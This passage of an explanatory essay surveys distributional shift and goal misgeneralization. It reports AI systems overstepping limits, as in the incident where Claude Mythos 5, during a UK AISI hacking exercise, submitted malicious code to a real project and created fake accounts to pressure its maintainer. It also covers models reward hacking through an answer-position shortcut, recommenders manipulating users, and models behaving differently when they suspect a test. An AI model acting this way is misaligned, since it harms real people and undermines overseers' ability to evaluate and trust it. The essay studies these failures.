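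One of Shah and colleagues' examples was an agent that other researchers had built for a three-dimensional world. The agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. When Shah and colleagues paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner and kept collecting penalties, although its past rewards were among its inputs. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The first was a failure of goals and the second a failure of capability. The failure of goals, in which the agent still acted competently, was worse, as Mikulik had suggested. Following the bad partner earned a large negative reward, while acting randomly would usually have earned 0 or 1.

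A simpler case involved Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers prompted it with ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before working out a sum. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and, once told, correctly answered 8. It could do the arithmetic, but its behavior fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

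Classifying a failure also requires knowing what training rewarded. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model tuned on human judgments to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues left open whether this was goal misgeneralization. It would be if the training had covered mostly innocent questions, but OpenAI had told the people judging the answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one.

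The new name keeps Mikulik's combination of surviving competence and a different aim. It drops the word "robustness", and attention moves from the shift to what the system had already learned. In Shah and colleagues' account, the trouble starts when at least two ways of behaving do equally well in training and the learning process settles on the unintended one. Moving the coin is the occasion of the failure, and the learned goal is its cause. (The contrast with ordinary distribution shift is partly one of emphasis, since the diagnostic model was also bad at older patients before it met many of them.)

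An agent can also cause the distributional shift itself. In another of their games, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It was trained on episodes of 25 steps and then run for 200. The agent was so good at destroying monsters that none were left later in the longer run, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

By 2026 the new term "goal misgeneralization" was established enough that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed it alongside goal misspecification as a way for AI systems to become misaligned, and used the coin example to illustrate it.

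### Tests on language models

The closest counterpart to CoinRun for language models is the experiments by Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained small and medium-sized models on 1,266 of them by reinforcement learning. They made option A the right answer to every question in one version and shuffled the options in the other. Every reward was correct in both versions, but in the first a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested all the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

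Many of the models trained with the answer at A kept choosing A. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chose it 94% of the time and got 31% of answers right, compared with 82% after shuffled training. Guessing would give 25%, so the low score could mean that the model had lost the ability to do the mathematics. To test this, Mishra and colleagues looked for cases in which the written reasoning reached the right answer but the model still chose a wrong option. In one, a model worked out a price difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, and answered A. They counted such cases with a second language model as judge and, more strictly, by checking the numbers in the reasoning.

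| Model | Shuffled training (judge) | Answer always A (judge) | Answer always A (number check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 21.7% | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 15.6% |

The results for the 3B and 8B models supported the distinction between lost and retained ability, although the two counts differ so much that the size of the effect is uncertain. The rate didn't rise in the smallest model, so its wrong answers aren't evidence of hidden ability. The 14B model mostly avoided the shortcut, so there were few failures to classify.

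Whether these models had a wrong *goal* is a separate question. The CoinRun agent used its jumping and dodging to reach the end of the level. Choosing A takes no arithmetic, so these models kept their skill but didn't use it, which fits neither of Mikulik's two cases. Another of the experiments shows how easily one could infer the wrong goal. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the answer at A was asked to help choose a career. It picked "earning money by killing people" in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, but never when the researchers moved it to option B.

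*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) separated ability from behavior more completely. The researchers first taught a small model to play two characters, "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob", who does the reverse. The model played each about half the time. Reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions then raised its accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but lowered its accuracy on the same questions labelled B to zero. Since only the label differed, the model hadn't lost the ability to answer the questions but had learned to act as Alice. The researchers had planted the refusals, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it arises naturally.

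Stronger agents can also score differently on capability and alignment. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested whether command-line agents would use helpful cues while ignoring instructions unrelated to the user's task. GPT-5.5 was the most capable but had a comparatively low alignment score, while Claude Opus 4.7's alignment score was close to its capability score. This supports scoring capability and alignment separately, though the test didn't compare agents' behavior in training with their behavior in later use.

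Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, question how many failures belong at the goal end of the spectrum at all. They gave models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, the same tasks at least 30 times each and split the errors in two:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues measured how much of the models' error came from bias, meaning the same wrong answer every time, and how much came from variance, meaning answers that differ between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. They concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for inconsistency is good, but their measure doesn't separate failures of capability from failures of goals. A model that gives the same wrong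 answer 30 times because it doesn't know the right one has only bias, but its failure is one of capability.

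## What do machine-learning researchers, safety researchers and critics mean by it now?

Outside AI safety, the phrase has mostly kept its statistical meaning. To a machine-learning researcher, a distribution shift is a measurable difference between two sets of data, and its cost is the extra error it brings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls that cost the price of changing distributions. If $R_P(f)$ is the error rate of a model $f$ on the training distribution $P$, and $R_Q(f)$ its error rate on the distribution it meets in use, then

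$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f)$$

The diagnostic model erred on 9% of patients in the training mix and 21% at the new hospital, so $\Delta$ is 12 percentage points.

### A measurable difference

Knowing only that $P$ and $Q$ differ gives almost no idea how large $\Delta$ will be. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) therefore starts from a measure of how much likelier a bad event can become. It takes every event $E$ that has at least some small probability $\epsilon$ in use, and looks for the lowest ratio of its probability in training to its probability in use:

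$$\rho(\epsilon) = \inf_{E:\ Q(E) \ge \epsilon} \frac{P(E)}{Q(E)}$$

When only the mix of ages changes, older patients have the lowest ratio, 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. A mistake that affects 1% of cases in training can then affect at most 4% in use. But if even a modest share of the new hospital's patients are of a kind that never appeared in training, $\rho$ drops to zero and there is no limit. The paper acknowledges that this is true of most cases people care about in practice.

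Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize the standard definition, which counts data as out-of-distribution (OOD) whenever they come from a different distribution. Their worry is that researchers will believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when it holds only in limited cases. Plain difference is a poor criterion because almost everything meets it: last year's patients differ from this year's, and both differ from a photograph of a horse. Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types instead. For a model that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, examples might be:

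- **Transformed distributions:** the same photographs, blurred or darkened.
- **Related distributions:** cartoons of cats and dogs.
- **Complement distributions:** what the training data left out, such as horses.
- **Synthetic distributions:** artificial images, such as patterns of random noise.

The right response depends on the kind of shift. The model should still label a blurred cat as a cat, but it should decline to label a horse, because none of its labels is correct. A method that makes the model more reliable on blurred images could easily leave it just as confident when it mislabels horses.

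This vagueness affects even the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Many detectors use a trained classifier's uncertainty or the features it extracts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that neither reveals whether an input came from a different distribution. A cat-and-dog classifier may label an airplane with high confidence because it has some feature that separates cats from dogs, and label an ordinary photograph of an odd-looking dog with low confidence.

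### "Safety" as fairness and access

"Safety" can also mean something different in this literature. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) connect particular causes of shift to particular safety issues by comparing their mathematical definitions. They chose security (using AI to protect systems and data from cyberthreats), fairness, trustworthiness (meeting users' expectations in a verifiable way) and "democracy" (wider access to AI), and they acknowledge that there are other issues. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal, the main worry of the previous section, is not one of their four categories.

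Distributional shift is closely connected to fairness. One fairness condition, "risk parity", requires the same average loss for every group. The diagnostic model violates it at both hospitals, since it errs far more often on older patients, but the first hospital's low overall error rate hides the problem. Giving small groups more weight in training can therefore help with both shift and unfairness.

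They find another connection in spurious correlations. If nearly all the waterbirds in a set of training photographs appear against water, a classifier may learn to recognize the water and then mislabel a waterbird standing on land. One remedy is to learn only features whose relation to the answer stays the same in every environment. Replacing "environment" with "ethnic group" turns this requirement into a standard fairness condition, that a given score should mean the same probability of the outcome for each group.

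The link between distributional shift and access seems much looser. Researchers with little computing power can train on a pruned dataset, which has a different distribution from the full one, so methods for handling shift may help them choose what to keep. Liu, Tang and colleagues count this as safety because more people could then scrutinize advanced systems. That may be true, but researchers here use the shift to save money, and it is not a way for a system to fail.

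### Shifts that a system causes itself

In reinforcement learning, the phrase has a more technical sense. An agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, so the distribution of situations changes whenever its policy (its rule for choosing actions) changes. Take a driving program that learns by copying a human and makes a mistake on 1% of steps in situations the human encountered. Suppose, as a worst case, that the first mistake puts the car somewhere the human never drove, and that the program gets every step wrong from then on. Over 100 steps, the expected number of wrong steps is not 1 but

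$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^{t}\right) \approx 37$$

The road hasn't changed, only the car's position on it.

A related problem arises when an agent learns from a fixed record of other people's decisions. A hospital's records contain few trials of unusual treatments, so an agent's estimates of their value will be unreliable. If it always picks the treatment with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Any learned measure of what people want has the same problem, because a system that searches hard for the top score is likely to find it in a case the data didn't cover. Haider et al. (2024), writing on detecting unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning, noted that researchers had so far considered the safety and machine-learning perspectives on the problem only in isolation.

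Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, examined what happens when a system can improve its score by causing a shift. A news site's recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks can get better at predicting, or it can make its users more predictable. It might drive moderate readers away, which changes $P(x)$, or alter what the remaining readers like, which changes $P(y \mid x)$. Krueger and colleagues called a shift that the system itself causes "auto-induced distributional shift". Such a shift is not always bad, since a collision alarm that works well also changes its own data by preventing collisions.

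They tested learning algorithms on a task in which a learner can reduce its error by changing the data it has to predict. The learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the intended answer is always (0, 0). But if its prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying on the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always predicting (0, 0) gives an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number raises the error on that number to about 1.25 but removes the error on the other.

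Ordinary gradient descent passed this test because it corrects each prediction only for that prediction's own error, so the later benefit does not affect the correction. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had manipulated the task now scored better in the comparison, so failure could become common. In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Such drift was built into the simulation, so the result shows that changing the training method can increase the drift, not that real recommenders behave this way. Rotating the learners among copies of the environment removed the incentive to manipulate the task in the simple tests but did not work well in the recommender.

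Krueger and colleagues treat the recommender's behavior as a specification problem, whereas "AI Safety Gridworlds", which Jan Leike also co-wrote, puts distributional shift under robustness. The two classifications are consistent because the lava-world agent, unlike the recommender, did not cause its own shift, but someone who reads only the name of the problem could easily miss that difference.

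### A shift without two distributions

Safety researchers often use "distributional shift" for any important difference between training and use. In training, people watch what a system does, its actions have little effect, and its mistakes do little harm. In use, it may act unsupervised, spend real money or control equipment. If an agent behaves well only while someone is watching, researchers who use the term this broadly would say that its good behavior fails to generalize from watched situations to unwatched ones. This description has the advantage that nobody has to infer the agent's goal.

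There is an argument, though, that this use of the phrase is partly a metaphor. It relies on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no computer could run in full. The method considers every program that might be generating the data, gives a program of length $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and discards programs as soon as they predict wrongly. It makes no i.i.d. assumption. It has no training distribution, only one long sequence of observations, and so strictly speaking no distribution can shift. It also has a guarantee of the sort people hope for when they worry about shift. If a program $p^*$ generates the data, the predictor's total loss satisfies

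$$\sum_{t} -\log_2 M(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \le \ell(p^*)$$

where $M$ is the probability it gave to each observation that in fact followed. For a program of 1,000 bits, the total is at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence runs.

The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Another program might make exactly the same predictions as $p^*$ until a moment when a wrong answer would do great harm, and it loses no weight before then. If it is as short as $p^*$ and no other programs remain, the predictor gives the two equal weight when they disagree. The resulting loss is one bit, well within the guarantee, but the harm could be enormous. Dropping the i.i.d. assumption therefore removes distributional shift in the literal sense, but the danger remains.

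This seems right, and it identifies what the statistical definition lacks, since $P(x,y)$ records how often things happen but not how much harm a mistake does. The literal sense still matters for trained models, though, because a model can distinguish testing from use, and so behave well in one and badly in the other, only if something in its inputs differs between them.

### Models that notice tests

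Current models often pick up such clues, although they can misread them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) is about a hacking exercise that the institute, a British government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The exercise had a simulated target, but the model also had access to the real internet. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute reported no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that unsanctioned actions affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

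In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the maintainer, who was a real person, a simulated part of the exercise, and it behaved badly. This differs from the usual fear that a model will recognize a test and behave well until it is over.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the full report on the incident, doubt that this was an honest mistake. They replayed the episode in simulation and added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 now usually answered, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every sample they observed when they let it continue the task. They suggest that its safety training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct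 questions. That would be a distributional shift in the safety researchers' broad sense, but the institute could not check this because it lacked the necessary details of Anthropic's training.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified one 45% of the time when asked afterward. The newer Anthropic models suspected a test far more often, so the researchers could not say whether these models were better aligned or better at noticing the test.

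Suspecting a test does not always make a model more careful. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools' outputs were fabricated, yet it attempted delivery in 32%. A model may see no harm in attacking a target it believes is fake, but may hold back if it believes someone is checking its conduct. Counting how often models notice tests is therefore not enough. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behavior had changed.

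### What critics object to

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe object to treating failures in use as purely technical. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, they examined real incidents and concluded that the 2016 paper's vocabulary captured a range of them, but that understanding how systems fail requires a wider view that includes people and institutions. At the hospital with older patients, for example, "distributional shift" explains why the error rate rose, but not why the hospital bought the model without testing it on local patients or who should have stopped it. The 2016 paper deliberately covered only accidents, and a narrow subject is not a mistake. But the criticism applies to anyone who offers "distributional shift" as the complete explanation of an incident, because the term makes the change sound like a natural event when often somebody decided to use the system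 in a new place.

A more basic objection is that there may be no distribution to shift. Benjamin Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, has argued that the "data-generating distribution" described in textbooks does not exist, and that there is only a finite set of records that people collected in a certain way. Some of Recht's experiments show how hard it can be to pin down "the same distribution". In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and three colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set than on the original.

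This objection has little effect on the practical use of the term. Two sets of records can differ measurably even if neither comes from an underlying distribution, and a hospital can define a distribution by drawing patients at random from its files. The objection is more serious for language models, which developers train on text from many sources, then on human judgments, then on tasks with automatic scoring. "The training distribution" could refer to any of these stages or to some mixture of them, so the claim that a prompt lies outside it may have no definite meaning.

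The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses the phrase for what he considers a lasting limit of neural networks, that they generalize well within the training distribution and poorly beyond it. In experiments published in 1998, he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. People who see such examples expect 1111 to become 1111. The networks failed to copy odd numbers correctly because they had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. Marcus has since made the same argument about language models. The 1998 training examples fit "copy every digit" and "copy every digit but the last, then write 0" equally well, so the experiments showed which rule those networks favored. Other networks might favor the other one.

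ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, is a reasonable test of whether the limit is lasting. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The low scores in March were therefore not evidence of a permanent barrier.

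The scores don't show how well the models cope with shift, because nobody has measured how much the games differ from the models' training data. Developers have known the format since March and may have trained their models on similar games. If so, part of the gain came from widening the training distribution to cover games like those in the test, not from better generalization beyond it. Marcus could make that reply, but unless critics say in advance which tasks count as outside the distribution, they can reclassify every success as inside it, and no result could count against the claim. The gap of nearly 30 points between the two setups shows that the score also depends on the software around the model. Since ARC-AGI-3 measures only how well a model solves the games, it tests capability robustness and gives no evidence about whether a model would keep to the intended goal in a new situation.
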